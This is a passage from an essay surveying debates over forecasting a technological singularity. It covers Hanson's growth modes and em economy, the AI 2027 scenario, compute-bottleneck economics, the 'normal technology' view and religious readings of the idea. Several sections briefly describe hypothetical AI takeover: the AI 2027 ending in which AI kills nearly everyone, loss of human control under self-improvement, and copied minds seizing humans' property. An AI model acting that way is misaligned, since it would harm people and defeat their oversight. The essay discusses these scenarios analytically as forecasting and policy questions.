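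Nielsen's example from computer science was the Succinct Circuit Value problem, which asks for the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical switches, on a given input. This is easy when the whole circuit is written down, because a computer can work through the switches in order. In the succinct version, the computer gets only a short recipe for the circuit, and a recipe of 300 bits can describe a circuit with more switches than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists had proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, though that was strongly suspected rather than proved.

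Nielsen granted that limits like these are "arguably not so interesting". Most people want to know what will happen to governments, families and jobs, and he wasn't sure anyone could say much about those, since social forecasts do badly even in the existing world. But physical limits combined with other assumptions can have social consequences, and Hanson's later work depends on such combinations.

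### Growth in separate eras

Hanson began with the speed of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fit separate eras of exponential growth to 54 estimates of world output that go back to about two million BC, when there may have been ten thousand humans.

To join two eras, he combined their outputs x and y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

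where a controls how abruptly one era gives way to the next. If a is 1, this is just x + y. If a is very large, the total follows whichever is bigger, so the change is sudden, and if a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the start of industry, which also helped farmers.

| Era | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part | Doublings of output so far |
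|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. (Hanson's model also had more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit easier to get.)

To guess the next era's growth rate, he assumed that it would differ from the industrial era's by about as much as earlier eras' rates had differed from one another. The last two jumps, and an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers, had each shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such an era became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than it had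 since two million BC.

Hanson tested the method on the data available in 1900. This model put the doubling time of the industrial era at 6.4 years, almost exactly the later figure. But it dated industry's dominance to around 2060 instead of 2020, and so predicted 22-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, when the actual growth was 37-fold. Hanson concluded that forecasts of timing were less reliable than forecasts of growth rates.

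The growth rates have since begun to look doubtful too. For 2020, when the model gives the two eras equal weight, it implies world growth of about 5.5% a year, well above the actual average of the previous two decades. The forecast for the next era also depends heavily on the choice of formula. A sum of four exponentials fits the history almost as well, with an error of 1.8%, and suggests the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

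Nobody disputes that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that this could have come from continuous acceleration or from a new kind of growth. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that mathematics can do much to settle the question, because the data are "so bad". It seems reasonable to conclude from Hanson's paper that another great speed-up is possible, but to put little trust in its estimate in weeks.

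### A world of copied minds

People can't tell from a growth rate what life would be like. To find out how much more they could say, Hanson (2016) wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about one possible world. An "em" (short for "emulation") is a scanned human brain running as software, with the original person's memories, habits and skills. Hanson assumed that ems would be cheap to make, that owners could copy them and run them at different speeds, and that people would still understand brains too poorly to redesign them much. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived.

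He then went through the social and physical sciences, asking what each subject's standard theory implied about such a world. Where no answer was clearly most likely, he usually chose one that was simple to analyse.

Wages are the clearest case. Suppose renting the hardware for one em costs a dollar an hour and em accountants earn five. Anyone who makes another copy of a good accountant gains four dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until competition brings the wage down close to a dollar. Hanson expected nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. Biological humans could no longer earn a living by working, but they could live well on their investments, because they would have owned everything when the new economy began.

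The speed of light partly determines the layout of cities. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react. An em that runs a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres, enough for a round trip to a point 15 kilometres away. Such ems therefore have to live within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. Hanson predicted that most ems would crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes would take up about half the space.

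His predictions about daily life depend more on psychology. He expected ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of the working day and that end or retire when the day is over. He thought the original would see a spur's end as a part of life it chose not to remember, not as death. That prediction could easily be wrong even if those about wages and cities are right, since no human has ever been in that position.

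### Whether a detailed forecast is worth anything

Every detail a forecaster adds makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. Hanson accepted this, and in a passage that Sandberg quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he put the chance that events would go exactly as he described at "much less than one in a thousand". But he thought his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and at least 10% in any case.

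If a book makes a hundred independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in thirty thousand, but a reader can still expect about ninety to come true. A person choosing where to invest or which laws to propose mostly needs the predictions that bear on that decision to be right.

The predictions in *The Age of Em* aren't independent, though, because they share a few assumptions. If nobody ever emulates a brain, the predictions about spurs and em cities both fail. Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would come before other human-level AI has held up badly, since developers have made rapid progress with AI trained on data while nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument about wages holds up best, because it only requires workers that are cheap to copy, whatever they are made of.

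Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) also doubted some of the assumptions, especially that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built human-level AI from scratch. It still judged the exercise valuable, even if the chance of Hanson's world was much less than 50%, because people could ask how comfortable they were with such a future and how to improve on it.

Other critics accepted the assumptions but disputed the conclusions. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in Econlib (2016) that only a tiny, selected group of people would be copied. Employers would presumably choose humble workaholics who never complained, so typical human behaviour would not show forecasters how ems would behave. Hanson answered that most of his predictions would survive this criticism, and challenged Caplan to test five pages chosen at random. Caplan accepted the challenge in *Hanson's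 Predictions*, published on Bet On It, but remained sceptical. In a second post for Econlib, he put Hanson at around the 20th percentile of academics for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts.

Caplan called the prediction that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson had based it partly on his growth modes and partly on estimates of how quickly a factory could produce its own weight in machinery. Caplan answered that zoning rules, scarce resources and any task that ems did badly would slow everything down. If ems do 99% of the work on a project a thousand times faster, and humans do the other 1% at the usual pace, the whole project goes only about 91 times faster. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the rate of growth.

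Scott Alexander praised the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) but thought Hanson's world would not stay so human. He expected owners to remove the desire for sex, leisure and idle thought until ems became "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that these traits are useful at work. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who neglect their colleagues often lose out to those who don't. This is a good reason to expect the first ems to be recognisably human. It is a weaker reason for later ones, since competition would reward anybody who found a cheaper way to get the same benefits, and Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances.

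### Economics without people

*The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) describes the core method of Hanson's book as applying current social science to a future world. Researchers developed that science by studying people, who sleep, age, have children and can't make copies of themselves. Even if Hanson applied it perfectly, it might not describe a world where other minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions.

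Sandberg shares some of this worry. He observes that mainstream economists are busy studying the existing economy, and that expertise in a subject is often very different from expertise in its future. But he thinks social scientists can say something useful where they have found reliable rules that apply everywhere, and he agrees with Hanson that there are more of these rules than outsiders believe. For example, if two firms sell the same service and one can produce it at half the cost, the other will lose customers whether people, ems or programs run the firms.

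That reply depends on a market in which buyers can choose between sellers and owners are secure enough in their property to trade it. If one superintelligence controlled everything, it would have no competitors, and a theory of prices would be little help in predicting what it would do.

Ems are also an easy case for prediction. Sandberg calls them a small gap in the mist, because what is known about human brains limits what an em could be like, whereas it is hard to say anything about a world with AI built from scratch. *The Age of Em* therefore gives some support to the view that people can foresee a good deal after an enormous economic change, but much less to the view that they can foresee a world run by minds unlike their own.

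### AI 2027

Hanson started with a finished technology and worked out what kind of society would suit it. A forecaster can also start from the present and move forward a few months at a time. The best-known attempt at this is *AI 2027*, which Alexander published in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary American company whose AI systems automate programming early in 2027, then take over AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills nearly everybody. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control of the AI.

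The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They also collected comments from more than a hundred people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players played governments, companies and AI systems. They added the second ending later to show a more hopeful outcome that began from roughly the same place.

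This method has an advantage over drawing a curve because each step has to make sense to the people taking part in it. A curve can show AI systems improving every month without anyone having to say who pays for the computers, what the president hears about the systems or whether a rival steals them. With this method, though, one wrong step can make all the later ones irrelevant.

The team said it was less confident about its forecast after 2026. Up to then, the forecast largely extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so the old trends no longer apply and any error in the forecast carries into later predictions. If the first automated researchers are only half as useful as expected, the next system arrives late, which delays the one after that.

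Confidence falls again when the systems become better than people at everything. The team compared describing the systems' strategies to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They described specific strategies anyway, because saying only that the AI would find some way to win would have defeated the purpose of a concrete scenario. The last part of the story is therefore best read as an example of how things might go, even by a reader who trusts the beginning.

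The title also sounds more certain than the authors were. They thought 2027 was a very plausible year, and some thought it was the single most likely one. That is different from the year by which they thought the event would more likely than not have happened, which Kokotajlo put at 2028 when the scenario appeared and some of his co-authors put later. At the end of 2025, the team published a new model that put the full automation of programming a few years later than before, largely because they expected less help from AI before that point.

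Early in 2026, members of the team graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule. At that rate, two years of the story would take about three. This is a respectable result for a detailed forecast, and it shows the advantage of writing one that others can check. But it tests the part of the forecast that relied on existing trends, so we can't use it to judge the chapters about superintelligence.

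### Planning for several futures at once

People can also prepare without committing to one prediction. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, took this approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and asked which problems would arise in many of the ways this could happen. Their list includes new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, the moral and legal status of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space.

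MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities will disappear before even a safe superintelligence can help, so people can't leave every other problem to it. If a general uses obedient AI soldiers to take over a country, excellent advice that arrives a year later may be of no use. Countries might also find it easier to agree on how to share the resources of space while nobody knows who will be able to reach them first. Other problems can safely wait, and people will probably solve them better with AI assistance.

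This approach doesn't require knowing whether automated research will begin in 2027 or 2035, or which company will get there first. A law that prevents one person from commanding an entire army of machines would be useful in many futures. But the list becomes very long, and governments have limited time and money. To decide whether to work on weapons before the rights of digital minds, they still have to judge which problem is more likely to come first and how bad each would be. This kind of planning therefore needs rough probabilities, which Nielsen thought people could have.

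### How quickly the fog could thicken

If Hanson is right that output will double every 2.3 weeks, a year would contain about 23 doublings. When he wrote, the world economy took roughly 15 years to double, so 23 doublings at that rate would take about 340 years. If the difficulty of forecasting depends on how much the world changes, seeing one year into the new era would be as hard as seeing from the 1680s to the 2020s. So even if he is also right that there is no wall, the loss of foresight would look very much like Vinge's wall when measured in calendar time.

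Fast ems would have less trouble. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person experiences nearly three years in a day, so it could watch events, change its plans and look ahead again many times in a week. Humans who depended on the em economy for their income couldn't do this.

An arrangement that looks secure for centuries of em time might fail within a single human year. Hanson thought that ems might leave retired humans' property alone because they would rely on the same laws and financial systems, much as workers today don't rob retirees. Caplan objected that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, so many generations would pass in a human year that the chance over that year would be around 40%.

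## The view that there is no threshold

Caplan doubted Hanson's monthly doublings mostly because of friction, such as zoning rules, scarce materials and tasks that only humans can do. Some critics of the singularity think friction will prevent any threshold. They accept that AI may become extremely capable and change the world a great deal. But they expect each year to follow from the one before, as it did with steam power and electricity, so they think it is a mistake to ask what lies beyond the threshold.

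### Friction in 1998

The philosopher Max More summed up this view in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's concept: "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned two assumptions about what would happen next.

More disputed the idea that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. He pointed out that the world already had plenty of human-level intelligence in its people, and that cognitive scientists had not managed to use theirs to reach a higher level. A human-like mind on fast hardware would still have to wait for experimental results and cooperate with slower minds. He thought that millions of such minds working together would bring very swift improvements but no sudden break, and that a much greater mind might take years, decades or even centuries more.

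The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they can't edit or copy a brain, while an AI engineer can change a program, test it the same afternoon and, if it works better, install it on every machine.

The other assumption was that the world would change within hours, days or weeks of the first superintelligence. More argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be gradual, because it would need money and help from slow-moving organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), which would remove much of the delay.

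Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, put the objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. A resistive term represents something like friction. For example, the equation dx/dt = x² makes x infinite in finite time, but adding some resistance gives

dx/dt = x² − c·x³

If x starts at 1 and c is small, the last term has little effect at first. As x approaches 1/c, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Benford's own examples of resistance were glitches, power failures and "outraged humanity". He thought a small group might disappear from everyone else's view but would still need the rest of the world to get anything physical done.

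Benford is right that friction keeps growth from becoming infinite, but we can't learn anything else without knowing how strong the friction is. If c, the strength of the friction, is a tenth, growth stops at ten times the starting level, but if c is a billionth, it stops at a billion times that level. In the second case, most of what Vinge feared could happen before growth stops.

### AI as a normal technology

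Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known current version of this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that several slow processes come between a better AI model and a changed society, and that each has its own speed limit. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described four stages, using software as his example:

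1. **Methods.** Researchers build more capable models, which is happening quickly.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something useful, such as agents that write and run code.
3. **Early adoption.** People learn how to use the products. Programmers, for instance, found that casually asking an agent for a program was a poor way to make software for customers.
4. **Adaptation.** Firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology. Narayanan expects this to take decades, and thinks it has barely begun.

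Factories went through the same stages with electricity. Owners first replaced the big steam engine with an electric generator and kept everything else, but gained little. The large gains came after about forty years, when owners realised they could put power wherever they needed it and lay out the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

If AI follows this pattern, a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with little immediate effect. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with the atomic bomb. The first bomb had clearly worked, and it affected the war almost immediately. But when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI while others saw only a small improvement.

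Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary policy will still work because a system's capability, meaning what it can do, is different from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. However clever an AI system is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run experiments on patients. Regulators, employers and customers therefore get many chances to intervene after a model is released, even if models improve very quickly.

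Narayanan and Kapoor are much less confident about forecasting. One heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They note that a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react well to surprises, over policies that depend on a particular prediction.

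Their own forecast extends only to a world with far more advanced AI that people still control. They write "We do not know" about what comes after. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted computers. This is a prediction horizon, though it is not tied to any event in a laboratory, and they expect it to move forward as people learn more.

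Critics reply that a gradual start doesn't guarantee that later change will be gradual. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits its speed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what would happen if models became better at transferring skills from subjects with plenty of data to subjects with little. A firm might then be able to put an AI accountant to work almost as quickly as an experienced human one.

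The factory comparison also applies least to AI research. Most of this research happens at a few companies whose staff build the tools and use them first, so the loop could speed up long before hospitals or banks had reorganised. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

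Narayanan now says that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he thinks people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. One is an AI system trying thousands of small changes to a model and keeping the ones that work, as automated tuning software has done for years. Another is an AI system replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. He also says that even the second would not automatically lead to superintelligence, because much of what limits progress lies outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for instance, often needs clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

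In September 2026, however, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down at fully closed-loop self-improvement, and that this would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence. So he denies that any laboratory result would suddenly transform the economy, but accepts that there might be a threshold beyond which humans could lose control.

### Harder ideas and physical limits

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that self-improving AI probably won't take off even inside the laboratory. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, but in one of Bostrom's models it takes less than eighteen months. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts such unusual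 growth needs very strong evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and those left are deep down and wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but only by greatly increasing their spending on research, because research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

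Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. As in Caplan's objection to Hanson, the steps that don't speed up limit the overall pace, so an AI that designed a chip in a minute would still have to wait for a factory to build it.

Thorstad's third reason is physical limits. Engineers can't make a transistor smaller than an atom, and adding more computers takes more energy and more factories. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. If it did, machines would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he asks what "intelligence" could mean for that to be true.

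The argument from physical limits seems the weakest, because the limits may be very far away. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as fifty million brains. Physics allows far more intelligence per watt than current computers provide. Thorstad also argues against an extreme claim. AI that made research ten times faster for a few years might count as a threshold even if nothing became a thousand times more intelligent.

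Harder ideas are a more serious problem, but they don't rule out an explosion. Moore's law survived because the chip industry added researchers about as fast as the work got harder, and AI might add them much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a formula for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of technology = α·(C^γ·P^(1−γ))^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, C is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and P covers other inputs such as equipment. The number α sets the scale, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once technology has quadrupled. MacAskill and Moorhouse set γ at about 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending.

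Suppose the technology is AI software and the software does the thinking, so that C rises in step with A. If P stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.7λ − β). Progress speeds up when 0.7λ is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller. If λ is 1, for example, progress speeds up when β is 0.6 and slows down when β is 0.8. Both sides can accept that β is above zero, as Thorstad's examples show, but they disagree about whether it exceeds 0.7λ.

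This calculation also shows how there could be a threshold without a jump, as in an epidemic. Suppose 100 people have a disease and each infects an average of 0.9 others. After twenty rounds, there will be about 12 new cases per round. If each infects 1.1 others instead, there will be about 670. In the first round, the difference is only between 90 cases and 110, so a doctor might easily miss the moment when the disease passed the threshold of one new infection per case.

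### Whether automated researchers would run out of computers

In their formula, MacAskill and Moorhouse optimistically assume that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment, however severe. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. If a million automated researchers have to wait for the same machines, most of them may add very little.

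The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Nordhaus used the same measure for the whole economy. Suppose, for example, that thinking and computing power start out equally important. The table shows how much research output increases if AI multiplies the amount of thinking and the stock of computers stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
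|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the output | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase |

If the elasticity is below one, output cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much thinking is added. At 0.5, even an infinite supply of researchers would only double output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of this number for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared the companies' use of researchers and computing power with the cost of each. If companies switch heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes.

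In their baseline model, the elasticity was high, which suggests that automated researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more chips. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the newest AI systems. In that model, the elasticity was about zero, so extra thinking would achieve almost nothing unless computing power grew in proportion.

The two answers differ so much because the largest AI systems have been growing. If a company buys ten times as many chips while the experiments it needs also become ten times as large, its research resources grow tenfold when measured in chips but stay the same when measured in experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and on how much computing power companies used for research. Their result is therefore better evidence that the question is open than that either answer is right.

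People who expect an explosion can reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments. They might learn more from small models, or find ways to train large ones with less computing power. Either would let existing chips run more tests. This is plausible, but the gains are limited if testing always takes time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a model in which intelligence affects which idea a researcher tests next but not how long the test takes. In this model, a perfect judge of ideas is at most ten times as fast as someone who spots the best idea one time in ten and otherwise guesses. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect judge took about 95 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one, where each test was a hundred times faster.

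Luuk's ceiling holds only if intelligence can't speed up the tests themselves. Luuk also grants that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

Human labour could be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets computing shortages aside and distinguishes between AI becoming more efficient at tasks it already does and AI learning to do tasks that only people could do before. If research needs every task, the tasks that people still do eventually limit its pace, and only new AI abilities can raise that limit. For example, a company with thousands of excellent automated programmers could still have to wait for one human manager to decide which project matters.

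*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that companies might run short of chips to run their AI researchers or to train the next model. Any of these shortages would weaken the loop. But a shortage might be temporary, since AI could help people design chips and build factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to an "industrial explosion" as well.

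### What 2026 changed

Arguments that AI could not do difficult research became much weaker in 2026. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of science, though he allowed some exceptions in narrow fields. In September, OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

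The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman still doubts that such results lead towards a singularity. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that solving a problem is different from inventing a new theory, and that improving parts of an AI system is different from creating a process that sustains itself. He compares this with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many parts of a cell, but they can't get the parts to keep one another going.

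The comparison is a good argument against fully autonomous self-improvement. But progress could speed up a great deal while people remained involved, just as a car can go faster without being able to build another car. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical article, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. This estimate weakens the claim that automating part of the research would make little difference. It is much weaker evidence about whether the speed-up will continue, or about what would happen if companies could not keep buying chips.

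The case for slow adoption has held up better. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, and Narayanan observes that this has neither made programmers obsolete nor led to a huge increase in useful software. Companies release updates somewhat faster, but he thinks it is unclear how much customers have gained. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work. People still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Broader economic statistics also showed no clear break from earlier trends by mid-2026.

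This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but their opponents would mostly have predicted it too. If AI transforms research first and everything else later, the economy should look fairly ordinary in the early years. Better evidence would come from a period in which AI did nearly all the research at a leading company. If progress there stayed close to its old pace, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

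### Smooth changes can still surprise people

Even if there is no threshold, the future may be very hard to predict. Narayanan uses weather to show that even a superintelligence would have limits. Air moves smoothly, and the atmosphere never starts to follow new rules, but small errors in a forecast grow. If an error in today's measurements doubles every two days, it will be about a thousand times as large after twenty days, so instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

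A sharp change can also be easy to foresee. Water freezes at a definite temperature, and someone who has watched one pond freeze can predict what will happen to the next. So Vinge could be right that people can't picture the world a surge leads to, even if More is right that the surge will come without a break.

The speed of change also matters, even when growth is smooth. Suppose a parliament takes five years to recognise a problem and pass a law. If the use of a new technology doubles every ten years, it will have grown by about 40% when the law takes effect. If it doubles every year, it will have grown 32-fold, and the law may be designed for conditions that no longer exist. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of the singularity as one smooth curve is therefore not much reassurance by itself.

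Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to rely on resilience therefore works best in a soft take-off, when people have time to correct their mistakes.

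## The view that the singularity is a story that shapes events

Some historians, sociologists and scholars of religion study where people got the idea of the singularity, why they find it convincing and how it affects their behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor, like the people they disagree with, are instead trying to work out what AI will do to the world. Belief in the singularity still matters to forecasters because investors and governments act on what they expect, so a popular expectation can change the future even if it is wrong.

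### The comparison with religion

The science-fiction writer David Brin made the comparison in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's concept. He wrote that for most of history, people who hoped to rise above the human condition had relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. More recently, others had put their faith in knowledge and skill, a faith Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, space colonies and nuclear power too cheap to meter. He thought faith in ever faster computers was the latest case.

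Brin still believed that a singularity was very likely. He argued that the spread of weapons of mass destruction would doom people unless they quickly grew wiser, and he found this alternative "simply too awful to accept". That is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

Sandberg worried more about the effect on discussion. He complained that people ended arguments by declaring that "we cannot predict anything" about the world after the singularity, much as believers end them by appealing to the will of God. He also thought that people who saw the singularity as destiny would feel helpless.

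In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) compared in detail early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books on robotics and AI, drawing mostly on Moravec and Kurzweil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the parallels roughly as follows.

| Theme | Apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
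|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| What will replace it | A heavenly kingdom | A universe full of computation |
| How people will enter it | In purified bodies | As minds uploaded into machines |
| The order of events | Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its destruction | Technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life |

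The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn noticed the resemblance herself. Her essay *God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017) describes reading Kurzweil a few years after she left Bible school and lost her faith. The school had taught her that history was a series of stages and that the second-to-last was under way. Kurzweil also divided history into epochs and placed the present shortly before everything would change.

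O'Gieblyn calls such theories "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", the branch of theology about the end of history. She traces the idea through Christians who hoped to bring about the resurrection by technical means. Roger Bacon, a 13th-century friar, tried to make an elixir of life. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the late 19th century, thought people could direct their own evolution until they could raise the dead. In 1949, the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge, leading to an "Omega Point" at which humanity would join with God. His friend Julian Huxley kept much of this vision but removed the religion, and called the result transhumanism.

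In a later book, which The Marginalian (2023) quotes, O'Gieblyn describes her interest in Kurzweil as "a kind of transference", a way to keep thinking about the theological problems of her Bible school years.

This history fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Good. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a definition and a claim about machine design, and it doesn't depend on disliking the body or hoping for paradise. The history also fits badly with today's pessimists, many of whom expect everyone to die without any resurrection.

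### Whether an idea's origin counts against it

Geraci thinks the resemblance makes the predictions less likely to come true. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci points out that no apocalyptic vision has been fulfilled yet and asks why anybody should trust the latest ones. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* approaches the subject through millenarianism, the belief that a violent upheaval will bring in a perfect age. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar comparison without the theology. It adds AI to a list of ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

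The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler put the Sun at the centre of the planets partly because he saw it as an image of God the Father. His theology was no evidence for this arrangement, but the planets do go round the Sun. Similarly, machines might learn to design better machines even if a person could believe in the intelligence explosion only because they miss religion.

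The record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only people whose civilisation has survived can look back over past predictions of its end. A nuclear war might have been quite likely in 1962 even though it did not happen.

Geraci accepts that the comparison with religious prophecy has a limit. Kurzweil and Moravec can point to measurable progress in hardware and software, which he considers more promising than a vision in a dream. But in 2018 he doubted that such progress would lead to godlike machines. He noted that Kurzweil's team at Google was building software to suggest short replies to emails, and he thought the remaining leap was far greater than the singularity's advocates admitted. The leap is still large, but AI has since gone from suggesting email replies to solving famous problems in mathematics.

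A critic can also call a belief religious because the arguments for it are bad, whatever its history. Bringsjord (2011) argued on these grounds that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. The case depended on refuting the abstract arguments for a singularity, and on the observation that a sharp toddler was far more intelligent than the machines of the time. This kind of criticism is fairer because it can be tested against evidence, and the comparison with toddlers has become much weaker evidence against a singularity since 2011.

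Still, an idea's origin matters somewhat. If people badly want something to be true, they will probably check the arguments for it less carefully, so their shared belief is weaker evidence for it. Vinge wrote in his 1998 replies that he had probably been drawn to the subject by a hope that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He thought that any thinker who denied having such a bias was at least self-deceiving.

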